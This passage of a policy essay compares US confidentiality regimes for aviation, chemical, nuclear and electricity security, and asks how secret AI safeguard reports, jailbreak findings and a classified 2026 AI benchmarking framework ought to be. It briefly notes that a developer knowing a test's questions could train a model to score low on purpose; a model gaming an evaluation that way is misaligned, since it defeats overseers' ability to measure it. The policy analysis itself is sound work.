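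Alsup used section 525(d) to release what the contractor had told the police, along with related phone logs, documents and video. Both sides needed this evidence to argue whether the detention was justified. The information was almost five years old, and TSA had not shown that releasing it would cause any specific harm. The order set deadlines for background checks, required every recipient to sign an undertaking, and barred use of the material until April 2010 so the government could appeal.

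But the judge let the government keep secret its reasons for putting Ibrahim on the list. An earlier ruling had dismissed the federal agencies from the case, so their reasons no longer affected whether any remaining defendant was liable. The need-to-know requirement worked much as it would in a nuclear hearing.

The federal agencies later returned to the case as defendants, and the dispute over documents continued. By the time of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Compel*, the dispute had narrowed to two classified documents and eight that the government was withholding as SSI or law-enforcement material. At the trial, Alsup cleared the courtroom whenever SSI came up. A transcript published by Papers, Please! records an exchange with a spectator who had to leave despite holding a "secret" security clearance.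 A law professor whom the government had approved to receive SSI for this trial, as a consultant to Ibrahim's lawyers, was allowed to stay.

In January 2014, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said in a *Public Notice and Summary of Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) that he thought the whole ruling should be public. The ruling stayed sealed until April so that the government could ask an appeals court to keep it secret. Alsup ordered Ibrahim's removal from the watchlists after the Justice Department acknowledged that a clerical error had put her on them, as Courthouse News reported.

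The process got evidence to people who needed it, but the 2009 order did not release the part containing the most revealing fact. When disclosure depends on what a litigant needs for one claim, a mistake that nobody outside the agency knows about can easily stay hidden. For the same reason, a reviewer of an AI safeguard report should probably see the whole report, not just the passages they can already justify needing.

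Plaintiffs did better in a more recent Massachusetts lawsuit over the terrorist watchlist. The government asked the court to decide whether some plaintiffs had the right to sue, based on evidence their lawyers could not read. Judge Mastroianni (2025) called this "entirely contrary to the judiciary's history and tradition" and ordered the government to give the lawyers the evidence once they had passed the checks and a protective order was in place. The protective order would still keep the evidence from their clients.

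Federal judges outside TSA made these decisions, whereas an NRC hearing officer works inside the NRC. But section 525(d) helps only people with a federal lawsuit. An independent researcher would normally have to ask TSA for a "conditional disclosure", which gives TSA control over who checks its work. TSA can grant one if it finds that sharing specific records under set conditions would not harm security.

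### Protecting people who report mistakes

TSA can require an airport to produce its security plan, but regulators have a harder time making a pilot report a misheard instruction that nobody else noticed and that caused no accident. They want to know about such mistakes because several similar ones may reveal a danger while there is still time to remove it, but the people who know about them may fear punishment, lawsuits or bad publicity.

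Several voluntary programmes are meant to overcome that fear. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others and removes identifying details before sharing them. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, it can act as an intermediary between the person reporting and the agency that might punish them. The Aviation Safety Action Program collects reports from employees of participating airlines and major repair stations. Under Flight Operations Quality Assurance, airlines analyse flight recorder data for signs of safety problems.

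The airlines let FAA staff inspect the flight data but would not let them take it away, because a copy held by the government might be subject to a FOIA request. Congress responded in 1996 by allowing the FAA to protect voluntary reports. The agency did so in part 193 of Title 14, which it explained in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001).

The FAA can protect information under part 193 only after finding that it was provided voluntarily and concerns safety or security. The FAA must also find that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information, that receiving it helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's duties. It need not find that the information would be useful to an attacker. According to the eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the FAA then refuses FOIA requests for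 the information and shares it with another agency only after that agency promises in writing to protect it.

Some commenters on the draft rule thought it would let the industry hide safety problems. The FAA replied that under the rule it would learn about problems it otherwise would not hear of, and could have them corrected. Congress had similarly argued that the public would lose nothing because it was not getting this information anyway.

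Other commenters asked why the FAA didn't make the reports compulsory. It answered that companies under a legal duty to report tend to provide "exactly what is required and nothing more". This is a good argument for keeping reports of near misses and hunches voluntary, because a regulator can't easily define them in advance. It is weaker for routine flight data, which airlines already collect and a regulator could specify. Congress's argument has the same limit, because confidentiality deprives the public of information that the government could have required and published.

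The FAA also declined to promise that it would always publish summaries with names removed. Airlines worried that even such summaries might be misunderstood, and the agency feared losing participants. The FAA decides what to publish for each programme and tells participants in advance. Fully anonymous reports would be safer for the people who file them, but the FAA could not then ask them follow-up questions or require them to fix the problem.

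Part 193 protects only the copy submitted under the programme, so the FAA can still use or release the same facts if it learns them another way. A court can also order disclosure. The rule does not cover data that an airline keeps to itself. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a judge made the airline give its safety data to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to AviationPros' *More Protection?*. Part 193 also does not protect an employee from being fired or determine whether the FAA will punish a mistake. Those questions depend on whistleblower law and each programme's enforcement policy.

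### Attackers and reporters

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a regulator that a software update switched off the output filter for a weekend, and that the next update could do it again. Until the company fixes the fault, publishing a technical description of it would help an attacker, even with the engineer's name removed.

After the repair, publishing the description could help other developers avoid the same fault. The engineer's name still needs protection, because the employer could retaliate years later. The method should therefore be kept secret from attackers only until it stops working, but the reporter's identity should stay confidential much longer, so a single label with one expiry date would not suit both.

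The FAA defines "de-identified" information as having both company and personal names removed. Removing company names would work less well for frontier AI, which has so few developers that the details of an incident could easily identify one. It would also hide from customers which company had the problem. That might be a fair trade for learning about a near miss that the company had no duty to disclose, but not for the contents of a safeguard report that the law already required.

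Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California consider both a system for reporting harm from released AI models and legal protection for whistleblowers. Part 193 is a useful model for the voluntary part of such a system. A developer that must file a safeguard report does not need a promise of confidentiality as an incentive, and any decision to keep the report secret should depend on what an attacker could do with the text.

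## What do the chemical and electricity regimes add?

The American rules on chemical plant security matter for AI safeguard reports because Congress let the law behind them expire, and an intruder broke into the government system that held the plants' security plans. The rules for the power grid are useful because they give outsiders a regular way to request protected files and put a time limit on the protected label.

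### What chemical plants handed over

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme in 2007, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), the United States had about 45,000 chemical facilities in 2023, and CISA had classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held.

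A plant with more than a set amount of a listed chemical first filled in a survey, the Top-Screen, about how much of the chemical it had and how it was stored. A high-risk plant then submitted a vulnerability assessment, which could include the location of its security features, and a site security plan explaining how it would address each weakness. An attacker with all three documents would know which chemicals were worth stealing and how the plant protected them.

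The label for this material was Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) lists the documents it covers, including assessments, plans and inspection records, and lets the department add anything it considers similar. The list has no harm test, so a security plan is CVI whether or not disclosing it would cause harm. The rule also has no counterpart to the nuclear provision on corrected defects, so an assessment of a fence stays protected even after the plant has rebuilt the fence.

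Like the nuclear rules, this one binds anyone who receives information that they should know is protected. The penalties are civil, however.

According to Coyle's specialist blog post *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, the label covered the report a plant submitted but not the plant's own records used to write it. The same distinction would let AI developers' engineers keep using their ordinary notes, but it would also leave those notes an easier target than the report.

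### Access after a short training course

According to CISA's *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, people could read CVI only if they had a need to know and an Authorized User number. They got the number by taking a training course and submitting an application, which CISA estimated took half an hour. The department could also require a background check or a non-disclosure agreement.

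The Federal Register's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) counts 11,444 applications through this route in 2020 and 14,252 in 2022. CISA assumed that most came from plants' own security officers and some from contractors and state and local employees.

Half an hour of training may well stop an honest employee from emailing a security plan to the wrong person, though it won't expose a spy. CISA also attached a cover sheet, *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, to the files, warning readers that by accepting the attached document they agreed to the rules and gained access to that document only.

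Plant staff had easy access to the information, but others with a good reason to see it did not always get it. The rule allowed local officials to qualify as having a need to know, yet GAO had to urge the department to share information with first responders, according to HSToday's *GAO*. Coyle suggests that any replacement programme should presume that first responders, police and congressional staff need to know. That presumption makes sense for fire crews, who have to learn what is in the tanks before a fire starts. An AI law could likewise presume, before any emergency, that the officials who would handle it need to know.

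### Substitutes for evidence in court

Each CVI document carried a warning that courts and agencies must treat it as classified information. If the government took a plant to court for breaking the chemical security law, the Secretary of Homeland Security alone decided who could see CVI.

A defendant could still try to obtain a document through the court. The government could then ask the judge, without the defendant present, for permission to black out parts of it, supply a summary or admit the facts it would tend to prove. The judge read the original in private and had to agree if they found the substitute good enough for the defendant to prepare a defence. If the judge refused, the government could appeal at once.

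Suppose the government accuses a plant of leaving an alarm unmonitored since May, and the plant wants an inspection report showing that the alarm was working in June. The government could admit that fact, and nobody would need to read the rest of the report. An AI regulator could likewise admit that a developer warned it in February about a serious gap, and it would not have to describe the gap.

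The rule was much harsher on people in other lawsuits, who could not see CVI unless the Secretary chose to allow it. Someone suing in federal court can get aviation security records by showing a substantial need for them, but neighbours suing over an explosion could not get the plant's security plan that way. An AI law that copied this rule could prevent people injured by a failed safeguard from reading the report, even though they would have an unusually good reason to read it.

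### When the law expired

Congress had authorised the chemical programme only until July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). From 28 July, CISA could no longer inspect plants or make them follow their security plans.

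The secrecy rule lapsed with the rest of the programme. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still included the chemical security rules in August 2026, but the Federal Register notice describes the text as "inactive". The plants' fences and tanks had not changed, so the old files were still just as useful to an attacker.

CISA kept treating those files as CVI, relying on another statute that requires it to protect the material it receives from unauthorised disclosure and use it only for official duties. This was a reasonable stopgap for the government's own copies, but a law about CISA's duties probably would not let the department fine a plant's former contractor for sharing an old security plan. If Congress writes an AI reporting law with an expiry date, it should make the confidentiality provisions permanent, so that they outlast the duty to report.

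Protecting new information is also a problem. CISA now offers chemical plants a voluntary advice programme called ChemLock. According to Coyle, the agency never applied CVI protection to ChemLock because it saw no legal authority to do so. A plant that asks for help with a weak fence therefore does not get the protection that plants had when the law required them to report.

Homeland Security has another label, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, for information that companies volunteer about important infrastructure. It is more like the FAA's protection for voluntary safety reports than like CVI. A document can carry both this label and the CVI label, and under the CVI rule anyone holding it must then follow both sets of restrictions. Even so, Coyle thinks any law authorising ChemLock would have to deal expressly with protecting its files.

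Plants probably talked to CISA partly because they trusted its staff, and not only because the law protected what they disclosed. Industry representatives told GAO that they used to discuss possible weaknesses candidly with CISA staff they knew, without fearing a penalty. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the representatives said that trust had eroded. GAO spoke to only six companies, three trade associations and an industry council, so other plants may feel differently.

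GAO also tried to examine the old programme's inspection and enforcement figures but could not use them, because CISA no longer kept them in a form that ensured their quality. The public never had access to the plans and inspection reports, and government auditors now cannot readily measure what the programme achieved.

### The intrusion of January 2024

Six months after the lapse, an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system through which plants had sent their submissions. The intruder exploited flaws in a remote-access product from Ivanti and installed a "webshell", a program for running commands on somebody else's machine. CISA discovered the intrusion on 26 January 2024 and took the system offline. A week earlier, it had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products, and it says it quickly followed the order itself.

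CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder may have reached: Top-Screen surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, user accounts and the personal details of people the government had checked for terrorist ties. In a letter to those affected, CISA (2024) also listed the accounts of authorised CVI users. CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder copied any of it or got beyond the Ivanti device.

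However, the department told Congress, in a notice that Senator Grassley (2025) published, that the system was "antiquated" and gave CISA little ability to see what had happened inside it. CISA therefore could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". It had also stored copies of the encryption keys in the same system, though it said the design would have hidden them from the intruder. Coyle points out that this was the only known attack on the system in more than fifteen years, and that nobody has identified any CVI exposed by the attack.

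The personal details belonged to 506,191 people. The department told GAO that its checks on about half a million people had found 13 on the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA stopped checking people when the programme lapsed, but it still had their records when it found the intruder in January. It had never had authority to collect their addresses, so it could not warn them directly and asked the plants to pass the message on. CISA's letter is dated 20 June, nearly five months after it found the intruder.

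Under the CVI rule, the department destroys protected information once it no longer needs it, subject to federal records laws. CISA had some reason to keep the files, because it hoped Congress would revive the programme and people with a need to know were still asking for them. But files describing plants' weaknesses remain a target for as long as they exist, even if nobody still uses them to make plants safer.

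Central storage would be even riskier for AI. Someone who steals a working jailbreak can use it from anywhere within minutes, but using a chemical plant's stolen security plan requires traveling to the plant and getting past the fence. A regulator that collected every developer's full safeguard report would hold descriptions of all their unrepaired weaknesses in one place.

The regulator could instead leave the most dangerous pages on each developer's own systems and send inspectors to read them there. To detect changes a developer might make between visits, it could keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes but does not reveal the contents. Developers' systems can be hacked too, but a single break-in would expose only one company's weaknesses.

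### What the electricity regulator protects

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, gas pipelines and many dams, protects sensitive infrastructure information under the label Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). Congress strengthened these protections in the FAST Act of 2015, a transport law, and FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* put the changes into effect.

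The main definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure. The information must give details about producing or moving energy, be exempt from release under FOIA, and be something that "could be useful to a person in planning an attack". It must also do more than give the infrastructure's general location.

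"Could be useful" is a much easier test to meet than the nuclear statute's harm test, since a great deal of ordinary engineering could be of some use to an attacker. The requirement for specific technical detail partly compensates by narrowing what the rule covers. An AI version of the rule would cover the invented sentence about the 3,000-word filter, but not the one about the refused second test.

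The FAST Act also lets FERC or the Secretary of Energy designate information about the bulk power system as a protected category. Federal agencies need not release this information under FOIA, and state, local and tribal authorities must not release it under their own open-records laws. An AI law would need a similar provision if federal officials wanted to share full reports with states.

FERC requires the company that wants secrecy to do the initial work. The company must explain how the information meets the definition, and say how long the label should last and why. It must mark the sensitive pages or portions, separate them from the rest where feasible and, as far as practicable, file a public version with only those parts blacked out. If the company gives no justification, FERC can refuse the label and publish the document.

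FERC's rule is a better model for AI reports than the nuclear or aviation marking rules, because companies file the public version at the same time as the full one. However, FERC need not check a confidentiality claim when it receives one. It keeps the material confidential until it decides otherwise, and under the rule this does not count as a ruling on the claim. A company that marks too much material as confidential may therefore get years of secrecy before anyone examines its reasons.

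### How outsiders get access

FERC's CEII Coordinator handles requests from outsiders. The eCFR's *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator* shows that the Coordinator still had this role in August 2026. Unlike TSA's need-to-know rule, FERC's procedure is open to anyone with "a particular need" for the information.

Suppose a university engineer wants to study how a heatwave could overload a region's power lines. She has to explain why she can't do the work without the protected data, whether other information would work instead, and how long she needs the data. She also signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the Coordinator may ask for her date and place of birth. The company that supplied the data gets at least five business days to comment. The Coordinator then weighs her need against the sensitivity of the data and can attach conditions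 to its release.

If FERC approves her, she doesn't have to prove her identity again or sign another agreement for the rest of that calendar year. The agreement limits her to the purpose she stated and allows FERC to audit how she keeps the data. She can discuss the data only with other authorised recipients, so she would have to leave it out of her published paper.

FERC gives some people easier access. A participant in a FERC proceeding can sign a protective agreement and ask the company directly for the full document, which the company must supply within five business days unless somebody objects. Landowners near a proposed project can get detailed maps of its route by proving they own their land, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. FERC evidently accepts that people directly affected by a project should not have to argue for access as a stranger would.

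For AI, FERC's procedure, which requires a signed agreement and a check on the requester's identity, would suit a researcher who wants test results or a description of how a developer monitors its users. It would be weak protection for a jailbreak that still works, because it does not require fingerprints or a full background investigation.

### Time limits, appeals and sanctions

A CEII designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. If FERC does nothing, the designation lapses, but the information stays confidential until the Coordinator decides to remove the label. People who received the information under an agreement must also keep protecting it. The five-year limit therefore serves only as a reminder for FERC to review the file.

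FERC could reverse that default by publishing the document after five years unless the company had justified a renewal. Five years would be far too long for AI safeguards. Anthropic expects to fix many newly found weaknesses within days, so a rule could reasonably require a developer to renew its claim every few months.

Both requesters and companies can appeal to FERC's General Counsel. A requester has 20 business days to challenge a refusal, and a company can object when FERC proposes to remove a label. The General Counsel normally has 20 business days to decide, after which the loser can go to a federal district court. The General Counsel works for the agency whose decision is in dispute, but because the deadlines are short, a requester can reach an independent judge fairly quickly.

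The rule's sanctions apply to FERC's own staff and commissioners. An employee who knowingly leaks CEII can lose their job or be referred for prosecution, and FERC may refer a commissioner to the Department of Energy's inspector general. The rule sets no penalty for an outsider who breaks a non-disclosure agreement, or for a company that claims the CEII label without good reason. An AI law should probably penalize both, since a developer that faces no penalty for overclaiming will tend to redact too much.

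### Whether to name utilities that broke the rules

Utilities can be fined for breaking mandatory cybersecurity standards, and FERC had to decide whether the public should know which utilities had broken them. In 2019 its staff and the industry body that enforces the standards proposed publishing each violator's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the fine, while keeping the technical details secret. In 2020 they dropped the plan and chose to keep each filing entirely confidential.

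There is a real security argument for that outcome. Attackers who learn that a utility was fined know that its defences were recently poor, and they may guess that it has weaknesses besides the one it fixed. But the decision also shields a badly run utility from scrutiny by its customers and investors, who have no other easy way to learn that it broke the rules. TSA handles the same problem less drastically, by waiting twelve months before naming an airport.

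FERC publishes general lessons from its cybersecurity audits, including those of 2026. These can help other utilities avoid the same faults, but holding a particular company to account requires its name. An AI regulator could wait to name a developer until the fault was repaired, with a deadline so that a slow repair did not delay the announcement indefinitely.

### Reading without copying

Chemical plants also have to estimate how a serious accident would affect their neighbours, such as how far toxic gas might spread. Neighbours have reason to want these estimates, but a complete national list would help a terrorist choose a target. Under a 1999 law, the government therefore opened federal reading rooms where anyone could read a limited number of these files but not copy them.

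Together, the two limits let somebody living beside a plant read about that plant and perhaps a few others, while a person trying to assemble the national list would have had to make a great many visits. The government did not have to judge whether each reader had a good enough reason. But the limits made access harder for people who lived far from a reading room and for researchers who wanted to compare large numbers of plants.

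The argument over what chemical plants should disclose has continued under a newer Environmental Protection Agency rule that required high-risk plants to give the public more information. Bean and Kolodny, two former CISA officials, objected in a comment to the agency that the requirement had caused concern and even "alarm" at plants and among law enforcement. They had worked on protecting plants from attack, and a neighbour worried about a gas leak might weigh the risks differently.

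A reading room that bans copying would protect some parts of an AI safeguard report, such as detailed test results, but not a jailbreak short enough to memorise. Detailed test results run to thousands of entries, so a visitor would leave with only a general impression of how well the safeguards performed.

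## How do classified annexes and paired public reports work?

A government body that must report on a sensitive subject often writes two documents, one for the public and a secret one for officials and legislators. American laws usually allow this with one sentence stating that the report "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex".

### What an annex contains and who reads it

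The sentence appears throughout the intelligence authorisation acts, in which Congress approves the work of the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. If one of these acts required the Director of National Intelligence to report on a foreign country's hacking, the director's staff would put general findings in the main report and anything that could expose an informant or an intercepted message in the annex. Under the presidential order on classified information, officials should use a separate addendum whenever practicable if only a small part of a document is secret.

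The annex goes to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do. A House member who is not on the intelligence committee can ask to read an annex in a secure room after signing an oath of secrecy, but can't then describe it to voters or show it to an outside expert.

The usual statutory sentence, which requires an unclassified report but allows a classified annex, sets no minimum for the public part. An agency could publish two pages of generalities, put all its reasoning in the annex and still comply. An AI law that borrowed the sentence should therefore require the public part to state at least the conclusion, the method and the subject of each withheld section. It would also need a label other than "classified" for the secret part, because a developer cannot classify its own report.

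Congress also writes secret documents, some of which have legal force. An intelligence authorisation act approves the agencies' budgets in a classified "Schedule of Authorizations", which is binding because the act's public text refers to it. The committees also write a classified annex of detailed instructions to the agencies. The annex normally explains the law and is not part of it, but an agency that ignores the instructions risks trouble over its next budget. A 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish one total each year for the national intelligence programme.

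A classified annex that contains evidence makes it harder for the public to check a conclusion, but one that contains rules is more troubling, because people outside the government may have to follow, or live with, rules they can't read.

### The spent-fuel study

Nuclear plants store used fuel in deep pools because it stays hot for years. In 2003 Robert Alvarez and seven co-authors argued in *Science & Global Security* that terrorists might drain a pool, and that the fuel's metal casing could then catch fire and contaminate a large area. The NRC disagreed, and Congress then asked the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, to find out who was right.

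The academy's committee could use classified studies and Safeguards Information that Alvarez and his co-authors could not see. It finished a classified report in July 2004 for Congress, the NRC and the Department of Homeland Security. The academy and the NRC then disagreed for months about what the public could read, and the public version came out in April 2005.

In March 2005, before the public version of the committee's report came out, the NRC sent Congress an unclassified response. The NRC argued that some of the committee's attack scenarios were unreasonable and that some of its recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. For about three weeks, anyone could read the NRC's rebuttal but not the report. A regulator that controls the release of a report criticising it has an advantage in the argument over that report. An AI law could remove that advantage by setting a deadline for the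 public version and barring the criticised party from publishing a reply before then.

The public version, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, still contained every finding and recommendation in the classified report, some of them slightly reworded, according to the academy. Readers learned that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a spreading fire could release a large amount of radioactive material. The committee recommended that plants rearrange their pools so that older, cooler fuel surrounded the hottest, and install sprays that could cool the fuel even if the pool lost its water.

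The academy left out the details that an attacker could use, such as how particular kinds of attack might damage a pool. Readers could therefore judge whether the remedies seemed cheap and sensible, but not whether the NRC was right to call some scenarios unreasonable. They had to decide which institution to believe on that question. The academy was more credible because it had no past decisions about the pools to defend, although the NRC had helped pay for the study.

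The committee concluded that restrictions on sharing information were slowing efforts to fix the weaknesses, because plant operators and storage cask makers could not get the NRC's analyses in time. AI developers would have the same problem if a government agency found a flaw in their safeguards and classified the finding, because the engineers who had to fix the flaw might not have security clearances.

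The committee also recommended that an organisation independent of both the NRC and the industry assess the plants' security measures, which the committee had not investigated itself. The public version made clear that the study had left a large part of the question open, even with access to secrets. A public summary of an AI safeguard report should likewise list what its reviewers did not examine.

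### The NRC's yearly report on mock attacks

The NRC has to test plant security at least once every three years, partly through "force-on-force" exercises in which a trained team pretends to attack the plant. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires it to report the results to Congress every year in both classified and unclassified form.

The unclassified report explains how the inspections work and gives national totals, including the year's security inspections, mock attacks and problems found by inspectors. The NRC grades each problem green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious, and combines the last three grades in the public totals as "greater than green". Depending on the year, the report also gives the number of exercises in which the mock attackers destroyed a full set of targets, or the number that the NRC rated effective, marginal or ineffective.

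The NRC does not say publicly which plant did badly, how the mock attackers got in or what equipment they reached. It says that plants correct serious deficiencies, or put temporary measures in place, before its inspectors leave. The committees in Congress get the result for each site.

Readers can tell from the totals whether failures are becoming more common across the country. But someone who lives beside a reactor can't learn from them how that reactor did, and because the grades are combined, readers can't tell whether a "greater than green" problem was moderate or severe. The NRC also runs the exercises, grades them and writes both versions of the report, so no outsider checks that the public one is a fair summary.

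The NRC inspects dozens of sites, so one failure in a national total could have happened at any of them. National totals would hide much less in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If a regulator reported that one of four had failed a test, the three that passed would have good reason to say so, which would identify the fourth.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government now has a secret test for AI models and an unpublished procedure for using it. President Trump ordered both in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and gave agencies 60 days to set them up.

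A "classified benchmarking process" measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model before the public does. The order requires suitable confidentiality and security terms for this access and does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

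Keeping the test secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which hacking skills American officials consider most dangerous. Neither reason applies to the framework. The order describes only the benchmarking as classified, and its confidentiality terms protect the models that companies hand over, not the description of the process.

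The secrecy of the process matters more if companies feel they have to take part. According to a court filing by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), ten days after the order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that saw this might reasonably doubt that the framework was optional.

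The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different concern, that collecting details of many companies' models in federal systems would attract attackers. The break-in at the chemical security system shows that the concern is realistic.

### A finished framework that nobody published

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). When asked about publication, an official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies.

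Some of the contents leaked. People briefed at those meetings told reporters that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). None of this would obviously help an attacker, and the storage and logging rules might reassure people who worry about theft.

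The administration has said little in public about why it won't release the text. Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP*, reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the document is still evolving. National security could justify removing particular passages. The second defence is weak, since agencies routinely publish rules and later amend them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

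In September, more than two dozen groups on the left and the right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, wrote to the president about the White House's AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also wanted Congress to see it before writing its own AI laws.

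The groups' request resembles what the National Academies did with spent fuel. The government could publish who makes each decision, how long it takes, how a company becomes a trusted partner and how a developer can object, while withholding the test questions and the passing score. The score is the hardest case because "standards" could include it, but a developer that knew the exact threshold might aim just below it.

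Publishing the framework would not show whether the NSA's test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already do secret work, so they could examine the test without making it public. But they depend on government contracts, which makes them less independent of the NSA than the academy's committee was of the NRC.

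The public may also have lost the closest thing it had to a paired public report on the government's AI tests. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect.

### The lawsuit over the framework

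Protect Democracy asked for the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the text, the legal basis and the names of the participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The group argued that it needed the records quickly because Congress and the California legislature were about to vote on related laws.

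The White House science office made the first release within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing legible in the 132 pages except the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

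The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page:

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal privilege) |
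| A draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The secrecy claims for the partner messages are the easiest to understand. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted. A thief could also use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to look for it. But neither reason explains why the criteria for choosing partners should be secret.

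The claim that the framework is classified is odd because a White House official implied in August that it was not. An agency can classify a document after somebody requests it, but only if a senior official directs the decision and the document meets the normal standard for classification. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the Top Secret test of "exceptionally grave damage". That would be a surprising description of a document that officials had just gone over with a group of technology companies.

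The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act fits a customer list submitted for security reasons better than it fits a procedure that the government wrote. Exemption 5 mainly protects drafts, advice and legal consultation, and courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide a final policy that they are applying. But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which is broader.

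FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. A judge could test that claim by reading the seven-page framework in private. By early December 2026, the government had not published the framework, and no court appeared to have ruled on the exemptions.

### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

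Officials chose to withhold the framework, but they have much less choice about withholding tests of nuclear-weapons knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data". This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official classifying it, until the government declassifies it. The access conditions are the same as for classified information. Courts have not settled whether the government can enforce this against private citizens who work something out for themselves, because the government dropped its main case on the point, against *The Progressive* magazine, in 1979.

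The law makes it hard for an AI company to test its own model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design. Only someone who knows the secret answer to a design problem can judge whether the model solved it, and an answer key would itself be Restricted Data. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its 2024 safety documentation for o1. It had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, so it could not assess some steps in building a weapon.

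Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The agency's experts test Claude models themselves. In its 2025 documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic said that the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, which does not publish the results.

The NNSA drew on secret knowledge to write a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it without clearances. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, published in 2025, the classifier caught about 95% of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. The results give the public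 some evidence of how well the filter works, but they don't show how much nuclear weapons information the underlying model contains.

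## When should a known weakness be published?

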